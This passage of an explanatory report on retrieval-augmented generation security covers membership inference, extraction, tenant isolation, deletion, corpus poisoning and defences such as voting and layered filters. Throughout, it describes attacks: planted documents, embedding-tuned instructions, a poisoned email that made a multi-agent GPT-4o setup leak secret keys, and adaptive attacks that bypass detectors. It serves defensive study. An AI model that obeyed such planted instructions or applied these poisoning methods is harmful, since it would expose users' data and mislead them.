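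*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) describes a version of the attack that is much harder to notice. The attacker asks about 30 natural-sounding questions per document that the system could answer only if it had that document, then counts the correct answers. Simple detectors flagged some earlier attacks up to 76 times as often as this one. The attack cost under two cents per document.

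To compare attacks, researchers usually fix the false-positive rate, the share of absent documents that an attack wrongly reports as present. They then measure the true-positive rate, the share of present documents that it correctly identifies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Naseh and colleagues' attack identified twice as many of the present documents as earlier attacks did. But if an attacker tests 1,000 documents and the corpus contains only 10 of them, the attack will wrongly report about 10 of the other 990. Even if it finds all 10 real ones, about half of its positive results will be false. Testing all 1,000 would also take 30,000 questions, which a limit on questions per user would prevent. The attack works much better for someone who already suspects that one particular document is there.

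Extraction recovers the text itself. Xu and colleagues separate attacks that seek one chosen record from those that try to copy as much as possible of a corpus the attacker has never seen. In the second kind, the attacker can use each answer to decide what to ask next. In March 2024, simple prompt injection was enough to make GPTs, the customised assistants that people build on ChatGPT, reproduce text from their private files word for word.

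In a more recent experiment, *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) put 300 artificial documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal teams into one system. It tested the system with 90 prompts designed to obtain another team's documents, for example by claiming a different role or pretending to debug the system. Without permission checks, the search returned at least one forbidden passage for 72 of the 90 prompts in one configuration and 56 in another. The answers came from gpt-4o-mini, a 2024 model, but these figures count what the search returned, whether or not the model repeated it.

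These results are hard to compare with those of other extraction attacks. Xu and colleagues found that some studies count exact copies, others count pieces of personal data, and membership studies use a different scale.

### Keeping customers' documents apart

Leakage between tenants happens when one customer's question retrieves another customer's document, and an ordinary question can be enough. Arceo and Narsing also had users ask 300 plain questions about other teams' documents. Without permission checks, 98 to 100% of these questions returned a forbidden passage. They did so more often than the 90 manipulative prompts, perhaps because the extra wording in those prompts made them match the documents less closely.

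A result near 100% is unsurprising, since a search engine ranks documents by relevance and has no reason to withhold one that matches well. Permission has to be a separate condition. For a user u and a question q, Arceo and Narsing define the documents that a system may retrieve as

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

where θ is the lowest relevance score the system accepts and P is the rule for who may read what. When they enforced this rule, none of the 300 questions and none of the 90 prompts returned another team's passage. The model could not reveal what it had never received, however cleverly the user worded the request.

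The software company could apply the rule at any of three points. It could give the model everything and tell it not to discuss other customers' files, but those files then stay secret only if the model resists every attempt to manipulate it. It could instead search the whole index and remove forbidden passages before the model receives them. This protects other customers' files but often leaves the model with nothing to answer from. Suppose 500 customers have uploaded equal numbers of similar contracts, and each search fetches 25 passages. On average, 25 / 500 = 0.05 of those passages will belong to the customer who asked, so most searches will return nothing useful.

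Arceo and Narsing measured this effect. When they filtered after the search, the system found all the passages it should have when the index held 100 passages, a tenth of them at 1,000, and 0.2% at 50,000. A hostile tenant could presumably make the loss worse by uploading thousands of documents similar to a competitor's. Restricting the search to permitted documents from the start avoids both the leak and the lost answers. The complete permission check added about 19 milliseconds to each search, while the model took several seconds to write an answer.

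The check also has to run on the operator's server. Arceo and Narsing got the same perfect result when the user's software requested the filtered search, but an attacker can alter that software to request an unfiltered search.

Their result assumes that the system identifies each user correctly and labels each document with the right owner. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what an attacker can do. When access control works, outsiders learn nothing about a tenant's index, however many accounts they combine. They can learn something only if there is a mistake, such as a misconfigured router or an index that covers too many customers.

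Such mistakes can be hard to spot because a system often has more than one way to fetch a document. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a store of notes that several groups of AI agents shared within one customer's account. In all 164 attempts, a caller received a note from outside its group by supplying the note's identifier. A further test with an agent's own key confirmed that the code checked which customer the agent belonged to but not which group, a fault that a company testing only its search function would have missed.

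Giving each customer a separate index makes some of these mistakes less likely. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), Amazon's guidance recommends either separate indexes or filters that keep each customer's documents apart. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) went further and gave each department its own isolated copy of the system, and no attack prompt obtained another department's data. But the cost grows with every customer, including those who hardly use the assistant.

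Permissions don't protect against a planted document that the user is allowed to read. In EchoLeak, the permissions worked correctly and Copilot read only the employee's own emails and files, but the data still went to an outsider. Permissions do limit how much data a planted document can expose, so an assistant with access to one project folder can leak less than one with access to a whole company's files.

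### What deletion has to reach

When the travel agency leaves, it will expect the software company to delete its hotel rates. The company will have to delete both the uploaded spreadsheet and the copies the system made when indexing it, because the system answers from those copies.

The company has to remove every passage extracted from the spreadsheet, along with the passages' vectors. Attackers can recover much of the original text from vectors, according to research that Schneider cites, so *Securing RAG* (2025) recommends protecting vectors as carefully as the documents.

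Many systems also cache recent answers so they can reuse them without running the model again. A cached quote could reveal the agency's rates after the spreadsheet and its passages are gone. Cached answers need permissions too, or the system could give one customer's answer to another who asks the same question. *Systematization of Knowledge* describes experiments on shared services in which researchers recovered large portions of other users' queries, and notes that some frameworks label cached items by tenant to keep them apart. Logs can contain the same text, often in a separate system that more employees can open.

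Saved memory is the easiest copy to forget, because it may no longer resemble the file. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations might have saved the fact that the agency pays a certain hotel £80 a night. Pulipaka and colleagues showed that a hostile file can also cause an assistant to save notes. Deleting the file wouldn't remove them.

The company can find all these copies only if it labels each one with the file it came from. That is simple for passages and vectors, but an answer or a note may draw on several files. The safest course is to delete any answer or note that used the file, even if this loses some harmless information.

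Afterwards, the company can test the deletion by asking questions that only the deleted file could answer, much as Naseh and colleagues did in their attack. Xu and colleagues describe S-RAG, a tool that uses this technique, called membership inference, to let people check whether a system has taken in their personal data. If the assistant still gives the £80 rate, the company has missed a copy. If it doesn't, the company still has to check the logs and backups, since the assistant can't retrieve from those.

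## Does a larger corpus make a planted document harder to retrieve?

The model receives only the top-k passages, so a planted passage competes with just the few genuine passages that come closest to the question. This holds for the travel agency's files, which might come to a few hundred passages, for the software company's help pages, which come to several thousand, and for the copy of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues used, which came to 21 million.

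### The score to beat

Let s(q, d) be the score that passage d gets for question q, and let sₖ(q, D) be the kth-highest score among the genuine passages in the corpus D. A single planted passage p gets into the top-k if

s(q, p) > sₖ(q, D)

Chang and colleagues call the right-hand side the corpus competition level. Suppose the help assistant shows the model three passages, so k = 3, and an attacker has planted a passage about calendar passwords. It scores 0.70 on each of two questions:

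| Question | Three best genuine scores | Where the planted passage ranks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How do I reset my password? | 0.82, 0.79, 0.74 | Fourth, so the model never sees it |
| Which password does my calendar need? | 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 | First |

The corpus is the same size in both rows, but several help pages deal with passwords and hardly any mention calendars. Three good pages about calendars would keep the planted passage out of the second result, while the company could add a million pages about gardening without changing either result.

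New genuine passages D′ can raise the kth-best score or leave it alone, but they can't lower it:

sₖ(q, D ∪ D′) ≥ sₖ(q, D)

If the scoring stays the same, adding passages to a corpus never makes a planted passage easier to retrieve, and it makes it harder only if some of the new passages are close to the question. Some keyword scores can shift a little as the corpus grows, because they depend on how rare a word is in the whole corpus.

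To be retrieved, a planted passage only has to outscore the kth-best genuine passage, where k is the number of passages the system retrieves. Many help sites have one good page per subject, so the kth-best score can be low. If the right page scores 0.90 and the next two score 0.58 and 0.55, a planted passage at 0.70 comes second and is passed to the model along with the right page.

Large collections can also have few passages relevant to a given question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the relevance of the top five passages for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions, a test set based on Wikipedia. For most questions, fewer than three of the five were relevant. The others may still have scored well, because a passage can resemble a question without answering it.

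### Changing the number of documents

Chang and colleagues tested 11 standard collections, ranging from a few thousand documents to 8.8 million. They took 100 questions from each and added one malicious document per question, tuned to rank highly. The attack's success showed no visible correlation with collection size. FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, was as vulnerable as NFCorpus, a small biomedical collection.

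Competition from genuine documents did affect whether attacks succeeded. On NFCorpus, the fifth-best genuine document scored about 0.64 on average, and every attack got a planted document into the top five. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, the fifth-best score averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 where it failed.

These 11 collections differ in subject as well as size, which could hide an effect of size. That effect does appear in experiments that change the size of a single collection. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, got a planted document into the top ten for 84.6% of questions with 361,000 Wikipedia passages and for 74.2% in a test built from 21 million. With 58 times as many passages, the planted document missed the top ten for only about one more question in ten. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*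 (2025) also found that attacks became consistently less successful as its test databases grew.

*Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) helps explain the effect. The researchers attacked a system that designs proteins using records retrieved from a corpus of 712,248. The more genuine records they removed, the more often the system retrieved planted ones. Most of the records and test requests followed the same template, so every request had many close matches. When the researchers reworded the requests as free text, the retrieval rate for targeted attacks rose from 58% to 97% with the same number of records.

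Removing records at random removes some of a question's closest matches along with irrelevant ones, so the kth-best score falls. This helps reconcile the results, because a larger corpus makes a planted document harder to retrieve when the extra documents resemble the existing ones, and a comparison between unrelated collections won't necessarily show that effect. For the software company, adding 200,000 forum posts would increase competition for password questions, since customers discuss passwords constantly, but might leave the calendar question almost as exposed as before. A data void on the web poses the same problem, because few documents compete to answer the question.

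### Making an instruction look relevant

The malicious text in Chang and colleagues' main test was an instruction to ignore everything else and answer "Yes". It didn't mention the subject of any question. Without tuning, the retriever never ranked it in the top five on any of the 11 collections.

Untuned text can still be retrieved if it is on the subject of the question. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five plain, on-topic false passages per question. These took up 36% of the top-five places on MS MARCO, 48% on Natural Questions and 99% on HotpotQA, another test set based on Wikipedia. A lie about resetting passwords has to mention passwords, so it is already relevant to the question. An instruction to leak data has no such connection, so an attacker has to create one.

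Chang and colleagues did this by adding a few words in front of the malicious text. The embedding model, which turns text into vectors, is often a commercial service that anyone can pay to use, so an attacker can test which words bring the text's vector closer to the question's. The researchers' software automated this search, building on the best attempts. The words didn't have to make sense to a person. The attacker couldn't see the corpus and didn't know what similarity score to beat, so they aimed for the highest score possible.

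Five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval on seven of the collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, but about 15 tokens usually raised the retrieval rate above 80%. Tuning the text for one question cost $0.21 with embedding models from OpenAI or Voyage AI and at most $0.76 with one from Alibaba. Larger and newer embedding models were no safer. All eight that the researchers tested were vulnerable on a collection of financial questions.

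The attacker needs a good guess at which embedding model the target uses. Text tuned on the smallest Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, while text tuned on OpenAI's worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. The software company could keep its choice of model secret, but the attacker would have only a few popular ones to guess from.

### One email, two workflows

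Chang and colleagues also tested a complete attack, using real emails from the energy company Enron. They wrote ten questions that one employee might ask an assistant about his mailbox, and added one malicious email for each. Each email was designed to make the assistant run a program that would send out the secret keys stored on the user's computer. The assistant used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

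In a workflow that divided the task among several agents, GPT-4o leaked the keys in 80% of trials. (This is the average given in the paper's results, although its abstract gives "over 80%".) When a single agent did the whole task, the rate was 2 to 4%. The retriever returned the email every time in both workflows, so the difference arose at the influence step. The researchers suggest that the agent that ran programs trusted the one it received from another agent, without seeing the email or the user's question.

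The attacker might not have needed the tuned words. Putting a copy of the user's question at the top of the email also got it into the top five every time, and the keys leaked in 56% of trials. In another test on the same mailbox, where the email was meant to spread a phishing link, copying the question got it retrieved only about half the time, partly because the agent had reworded the question before searching.

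### From five planted documents to one

PoisonedRAG is the best-known demonstration that a few planted texts can succeed among millions. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question. Each text contained a copy of the question, to get it retrieved, and a short false passage written by GPT-4, to mislead the model. The collections had 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million genuine texts. Across eight models, all from 2023 or earlier, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer for 88 to 99% of questions, and for 92 to 97% with GPT-4.

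These results don't mean that five texts defeated millions. The system showed the model five passages, so five planted texts could fill every place, and they took up between 89 and 100% of the places on average. In general, all of an attacker's m planted passages get in if the lowest-scoring one, p′, satisfies

s(q, p′) > sₖ₋ₘ₊₁(q, D)

With m = k, even the weakest planted passage has to outrank the best genuine one. That is harder than getting one passage retrieved, but if the attack succeeds, the model's context contains the same false claim five times and nothing that contradicts it.

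When only one document is planted, the model's context usually also contains the correct answer. Qian repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with a single document on Llama 2, a 2023 model, and it succeeded for 48.2% of questions. Qian also had GPT-4 judge whether the answer endorsed the false claim, which is stricter than checking whether the claim's words appear in the answer. Lu and colleagues found success rates of 22 to 46% with one document on small models from 2024 and 2025.

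Zhang and colleagues' CorruptRAG attack deals with the contradiction directly, using one document that says the accepted answer is out of date and newer data supports the false one. A smoother version, rewritten by a language model, succeeded 55 to 77% of the time when Lu and colleagues compared it with their own attack, ToxicRAG. ToxicRAG adds invented events that supposedly changed the answer and a list of authorities that supposedly agree. It did better than CorruptRAG in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set and tied in the other.

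Lu and colleagues' results say much less about retrieval, because their indexes contained only a small part of each collection:

| Collection | Genuine passages in the full collection | Genuine passages in the index | Questions that retrieved a planted document | ToxicRAG's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 115–127 | 100% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 200 | 100% | 74–80% |
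| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 9,139 | 66% | 61–63% |

Each index also held 100 planted documents, one per question. These made up nearly half of the Natural Questions index, so the system could be expected to retrieve some of them. On MS MARCO, where they were about 1% of the index, the system retrieved none for a third of the questions. But when a planted document reached the model, the attack nearly always worked. Making the planted documents easier to retrieve would probably have raised the success rate on MS MARCO more than making their story more convincing.

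### What the attacker has to know

| Attack | What the attacker plants | What the attacker knows about the question | What the attacker knows about the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | Five texts per question | Its wording | Nothing, in the basic version |
| CorruptRAG, Zhang and colleagues | One text per question | Its wording and the correct answer | Nothing |
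| ToxicRAG, Lu and colleagues | One text per question | Its wording | Nothing |
| Tuned instructions, Chang and colleagues | One text per question | Its wording | The embedding model, or one like it |
| SilentRetrieval, Qian | One text per question | Its wording | The embedding model's internal workings and the best genuine passage |
| MIRAGE, Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE* | One text per source document | Only what a genuine document on the subject suggests | Nothing |

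Most of these attackers know the victim's exact question, which is unrealistic when the question is unusual. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) found that PoisonedRAG became much less effective when the attacker couldn't copy the question. *Confundo* (2026) reports that slight rewording can halve the effect of earlier attacks. Chang and colleagues' tuned text was less sensitive to rewording. Rewording the questions reduced its retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and tuning the text against several wordings at once recovered the loss.

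An attacker can also get a planted document retrieved by copying only part of the question. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents per question in SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents. They looked separately at 162 long questions, which averaged about 11 useful words each. Documents that contained two of those words, picked at random, reached the top ten for 39.5% of the questions. Documents with four of the words did so for 89.5%. Documents that copied the whole question always reached the top ten, although the five documents made up only 0.1% of the collection.

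SciFact is small, and planting five documents gives an attacker more chances than planting one, so an attacker might need to guess more words elsewhere. But people who contact a help desk often ask short, predictable questions. An attacker targeting "How do I cancel my subscription?" needs to guess only two useful words, "cancel" and "subscription".

MIRAGE doesn't require the attacker to know any real user's question. The attacker starts with a genuine document, such as a medical guideline, and has a language model list its claims. The model writes questions that six kinds of reader, from novices to experts, might ask about each claim, and works some of them into a falsified version of the document. The attacker tests this version on a substitute retriever and model, then revises it. Chen and colleagues report that MIRAGE beat earlier attacks on collections of medical, financial and news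 documents. The attacker still has to choose a subject and find a source document that covers what people will ask.

### Search engines that weigh more than the text

A vector index usually ranks a passage by its text alone. A document that a stranger added this morning can therefore outrank one that the company has relied on for ten years, if its vector is closer to the question's. A few well-chosen words can greatly improve a planted document's rank by bringing its vector closer.

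A web search engine also ranks pages by which other sites link to them and by their site's reputation. An attacker can't get these by adding ten tokens to the text, so the $0.21 attack doesn't show what it would cost to reach the top of a web search. The deep-research agents often saw planted text, but the researchers had put it on pages that the agents already retrieved.

Many assistants combine the two methods. A search engine finds a few pages, then a vector comparison picks the passages for the model to read. Tuned wording could help a planted page at the second stage, but only if the search engine returns the page first.

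*Semantic Chameleon* found that adding keyword search to vector search reduced the success rate of its tuned attacks from 38% to 0%. The words that bring a document's vector closer to the question's don't necessarily appear in the question, so they may add little to the document's keyword score. But when the researchers tuned the text for both methods together, the attacks worked 20 to 44% of the time. Chang and colleagues didn't test their attack against combined search or a reranker.

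### What each kind of corpus gives away

On the open web, an attacker can type a likely question into a search engine and read the pages that a planted document would have to outrank. SilentRetrieval exploits this by taking the best genuine passage for the question, changing some of the words and adding a false sentence. The copy starts with nearly the same score as the original, so strong competing passages are much less of an obstacle. The attacker can also publish a page, check whether it appears in the results and rewrite it. If the assistant cites its sources, its answers show which pages it tends to use, and Tran and colleagues describe attacks that exploit tendencies observed in this way.

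User-generated content is just as visible, and a comment's wording needs less tuning because the rest of the thread already matches the question.

An attacker who plants a document among a customer's uploaded files can't see the documents it has to outrank, but there are often very few of them. The hotel that sends the travel agency a contract can't see the agency's other contracts and probably doesn't know which embedding model the software company uses. The permission filter, though, limits the search to the agency's own files. If somebody asks about that hotel's cancellation terms, its contract should be the best match without any tuning, because it is the document the question is about.

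Outsiders can't read a private first-party corpus, such as a staff handbook, which makes it harder for them to plant a document that appears only when intended. *Semantic Chameleon* required its planted documents to appear for the target question and stay out of the results for ordinary ones. In a Wikipedia collection, the planted documents in all 25 attacks appeared for their target questions, but none stayed out of the results for ordinary questions, because their security vocabulary was so unusual there. Such a document might attract attention, but an attacker who doesn't mind that doesn't need to see the corpus, as Chang and colleagues showed.

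The help pages are also a first-party corpus, but they are public. An attacker could download all 4,000, guess the embedding model and find the questions that the existing pages match least closely. For a few dollars, the attacker could then write a passage that would almost certainly rank first for any of those questions, but it would have no effect until somebody added it to the index.

Every success rate quoted for these attacks assumes that the attacker has already planted a document in the corpus. Raising the rate from 48% to 97% would double the risk to the help pages, but the risk would stay small as long as outsiders had almost no chance of adding text to them.

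## Which defences depend on who can write to the corpus?

Once the software company indexes a forum, the web or customers' files, it can no longer rely on keeping outsiders from writing to the corpus. Many of the alternative defences also depend on assumptions about the writers, and these are often unstated.

### Deciding what enters the corpus

Admission control means checking a document before it enters the index. Its simplest form is a list of approved sources, which assumes that the operator knows who can write to each source. That is true of the help pages, but on the open web the operator approves an address that someone else can later buy. Approving a forum means approving everyone with an account there, and approving a customer's uploads means approving whoever sends that customer files.

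Review by an employee works only if the volume is small and the employee can judge the text. If staff change 40 help pages a week and each check takes two minutes, the checks take 80 minutes a week. Checking 200,000 old forum posts at the same speed would take nearly 6,700 hours, or about four years of one person's work, and the employee still couldn't verify most of what customers say about other firms' products.

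A digital signature shows which key signed a document and that nobody has changed it since. If the publishing software signs each help page, the indexer can reject a page that someone altered in storage. It can't reject an edit made through a stolen account, because the software signs that too. Few web pages carry a signature an indexer could check. If a customer signs a CV before uploading it, the signature identifies the customer, not the applicant who wrote it.

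A provenance record shows where a passage came from, who could have changed it and when the system took it in. The operator needs this record for several other defences and for removing everything from a source that turns out to be bad, but the record blocks nothing by itself. The indexer has to create it from its own information about the source rather than copy the publisher's name from the page, because an attacker can write any name there, as on the fake DeBank site.

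With provenance records, the company can keep a separate index for each level of trust. The assistant could search the help pages first and turn to the forum only if the help pages have no good answer. A forum post could then never change the answer to "What is the support number?" But questions the help pages don't cover, such as the one about calendars, would go to the forum, where a planted post might be one of only a few relevant results.

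Researchers have written much less about these measures than about the attacks they would stop. Xu and colleagues classified 64 attack papers and 56 defence papers by the stage at which each attack or defence mainly acts. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker plants something in the corpus before retrieval. Only four of the defence papers focus on that stage. Two of them describe how to trace a bad answer back to the responsible documents after the attack, and the other two, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, concern provenance.

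The problem is probably less neglected than this imbalance suggests. Passwords, editorial approval and access logs all control who can write to a corpus, and they are so well established that using them for retrieval doesn't require new research papers. They work best for a publisher's own pages. The shortage of research matters more for forums and the web, where the operator has no staff accounts to control.

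### Whether the model uses the label

The company could also pass the provenance record to the model, with each passage labelled "company manual" or "forum post". This helps only if the model uses the labels.

The available experiments are discouraging. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style outweighed the tag that gave its role. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested Spotlighting, which sets trusted text apart with special markers and tells the model to give it more attention. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but when software revised its attacks against the defence, the rate rose above 95%.

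Both experiments concern instructions, and models may respond differently to labels on facts. If the manual gives a refund period of 14 days and a forum post gives 60, a model might well use the manual's figure. Xu and colleagues list Credibility-Aware Generation, a method that trains a model to take account of where a passage came from. Its developers thought special training worthwhile, which suggests that ordinary models don't do this reliably.

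The company can have ordinary software act on the labels instead of relying on the model. A rule that removes forum posts whenever a help page answers the question works the same way whatever the posts contain.

### Ten passages and a vote

Voting among passages accepts that some bad text will reach the model and tries to outnumber it. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe a system called RobustRAG that does this with a mathematical guarantee. For a question with a fixed set of possible answers, it works as follows:

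1. The system retrieves ten passages.
2. The model answers the question ten times, each time from a single passage, or says that the passage doesn't contain the answer.
3. The system counts the answers and gives the most common one.

A planted passage can therefore corrupt only one of the ten answers. In an ordinary system, the model reads all ten passages together, so one passage can change how the model treats the other nine.

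The guarantee follows from counting. Suppose the attacker gets k′ planted passages into the top k. They push out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine passages and leave k − k′. Among those, let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and v₂ the number for the runner-up. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

v₁ − v₂ > k′

Suppose a customer asks about the refund period and one of the ten retrieved passages is planted. Of the nine genuine passages, six give 14 days, an outdated one gives 30 and two don't mention it. The correct answer leads by 6 − 1 = 5 votes, so the single planted passage cannot change the result, whatever answer it gives. If six passages are planted, the attacker wins by six votes to four even if all the genuine passages agree. The method can withstand at most four planted passages out of ten, and only when all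 six genuine ones give the same answer.

Open-ended questions are harder, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. For these, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each of the ten answers and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without using the passages. Each keyword counts only once per answer, so repeating a claim in a planted passage does not increase its keywords' counts. A second version combines the model's predictions for each next token.

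Xiang and colleagues tested the system with Google results for 100 questions from each of several test sets. They used Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, two small models from 2023. With one of ten passages planted, the system was guaranteed to answer correctly for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. Under two known attacks, it answered 51–72% of the short-answer questions correctly. The attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37–97% without the defence. The guaranteed share is lower because the guarantee holds whatever an attacker writes in the planted passage. That share fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as without the defence.

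Voting also needs several genuine passages that answer the question. If a help site has only one page on refunds, a single planted passage can tie the vote. The keyword version has the same weakness. With its usual settings for ten passages, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers the model was able to give. If only five passages, including the planted one, lead to an answer, a single appearance is enough. Large collections often have the same shortage, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues found with Wikipedia. Questions that require information from two pages are also a problem, because the model never reads the two together.

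### Counting writers instead of passages

The guarantee depends on an assumed limit on k′. Xiang and colleagues argue that k′ is usually small in web search because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top sites. This is reasonable for a question that hundreds of reputable sites answer, but less so for a data void, where an owner with many sites, such as the Pravda network, could take most of the top results.

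An operator who knows the writers can calculate a limit. If the system accepts at most m passages from each writer and the attacker controls c writers, then

k′ ≤ m × c

Suppose the company has a dozen editors and allows at most two passages from each. An attacker with one stolen account controls at most two of the ten passages, and six genuine votes would outvote them. To control six passages, the attacker would have to steal three accounts, and the company might notice.

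On a forum, anyone can open another account for free. An attacker who wants six votes can register six accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, so a limit per account doesn't constrain the attacker. Attacking the web costs only slightly more, since domains are a few dollars each, but each site also has to rank well. Without any limit per source, the attacker may need only one long page, because the indexer can cut it into ten passages.

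The company knows which customer uploaded each file, but that customer may have only one document, such as a hotel's contract, on a given subject, so a majority vote across documents can't override it.

The limit per writer can also fail for the help pages if one editor maintains everything about calendars. Both accepted calendar passages would then come from that editor, and anyone who stole the editor's account could falsify both. The defence depends on the number of independent writers who cover the question, which may be much smaller than the number of people on the staff list.

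### Three layers, one source of evidence

If each defence has gaps, several together might cover them. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested this idea with three layers:

- The first layer gives each document a suspicion score and blocks it if the score is too high.
- The second ranks the remaining documents by trust and drops the worst.
- The third asks Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 to answer from the surviving documents, and accepts an answer that at least two of them give.

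The researchers used the planted texts that Zou and colleagues had released for PoisonedRAG, five for each of 100 questions. The first attacker copied the question into each text, as in the original attack. The second attacker knew how the first layer worked, so they left out the question and gave each text an ordinary title. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Test set | Attacker | Without defence | With all three layers |
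| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86% | 85% |

The first layer accounted for nearly all of the defence's success against the original attacker. On Natural Questions, all 500 planted documents had a suspicion score of exactly 0.5, the threshold for blocking, and the whole score came from the copied question. Without the copied question, none of the 500 reached the threshold. The attacker only needed to read a description of the defence, without running any software or querying the system.

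Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the layers made the system worse on Natural Questions, but the evidence for this is weak. The rise from 56% to 62% comes from repeated runs on the same 100 questions, and the undefended system used one model while the defended one used three. The researchers saw the two smaller models outvote Claude on several questions it had answered correctly, so the choice of models could explain some of the difference. The results do clearly show that the layers gave no useful protection against the adapted attacker.

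The second layer failed partly because of how it measured trust:

trust(d) = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Consistency means how much of a document's vocabulary also appears in the other retrieved documents. Planted texts written to support the same false claim share many words, so once there are enough of them, they look more consistent than the genuine ones. The researchers expected this to happen when planted texts made up half of the retrieved documents, but it happened at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. If the system retrieves five documents, a single planted text already makes up 20% of them. An operator would have to measure the threshold for its own corpus, because the researchers' attempt to predict it from text similarity failed.

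Provenance has the largest weight, and the experiment made it unrealistically reliable. Every planted document carried a label identifying it as poisoned, whereas a real system would have to determine which documents were poisoned. Even with these labels, when four of five documents were planted, a planted one ranked first for 32% of questions in Natural Questions and 63% in HotpotQA.

The formula also protects every document from an approved source, because such a document scores at least 0.45 and the system drops only documents below 0.35. This prevents the system from dropping the company's own help pages by accident, but it also means the second layer would never drop an approved page that an attacker had edited through a stolen account.

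The three models in the third layer read the same documents, so a set of documents that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. The layer would help if their mistakes were independent. If each then had a 20% chance of being misled, all three would be misled only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. With the first layer bypassed, one planted text among five produced the attacker's answer for 13% of questions, two for 42% and five for 99%. Agreement among the models averaged 0.94 with no planted texts and 0.96 with five, so high agreement showed that the documents were consistent, whether or not they were true.

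When the models disagreed, the system removed the least trusted documents and asked again. By then, the least trusted document was often genuine. Even without planted texts, the system removed a genuine document in 11 of 100 questions because the models had disagreed, apparently over wording.

RobustRAG avoids this problem by giving each call to the model a different passage. A planted passage then affects only its own vote, even if all ten votes come from the same model, so separating the passages gives more protection than using separate models.

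### Defences that don't depend on the writer

A developer can try to make the model ignore instructions in any retrieved text, whoever wrote it. They can mark the retrieved text, as Spotlighting does, or train the model on examples of attacks. Some operators also add a detector that screens the text for instructions.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences of these and similar kinds, some of them against jailbreaks instead of prompt injection. The attackers, either software or people, could revise each attack after seeing its result. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth,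 PIGuard, 71% of the time.

MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model tries to take the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the retrieved text. On Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, attacks that used no knowledge of this check still succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacker knew how the check worked, the rate was 95%, because the attacker could write text that made the model act differently in the second run.

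These rates are for an attacker who has plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, can see their confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues say they aimed to find out whether the defences could be broken, and that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. Most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were unsophisticated.

How often an attacker can revise an attack also depends on write access. Someone who owns a website can rewrite a page and test it on the assistant each time the search engine updates its copy. On a forum, each attempt risks attracting a moderator's attention. Revising a planted help page requires another unauthorised edit. In all these cases the attacker can practise on a copy of the system, but the copy may have a different model or different instructions.

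Repeated attempts make a large difference in published tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security company Gray Swan for that 2025 model. A strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

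The measured 63% is much lower, so attacks apparently succeed quickly against some targets and almost never against others. An attacker who can choose among many questions or customers would look for the vulnerable ones.

More recent figures show that a model's vulnerability can depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports them from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document its developer published with the model. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

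By July, the results were much better. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the largest gains over Opus 4.8 in its agent tests were in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

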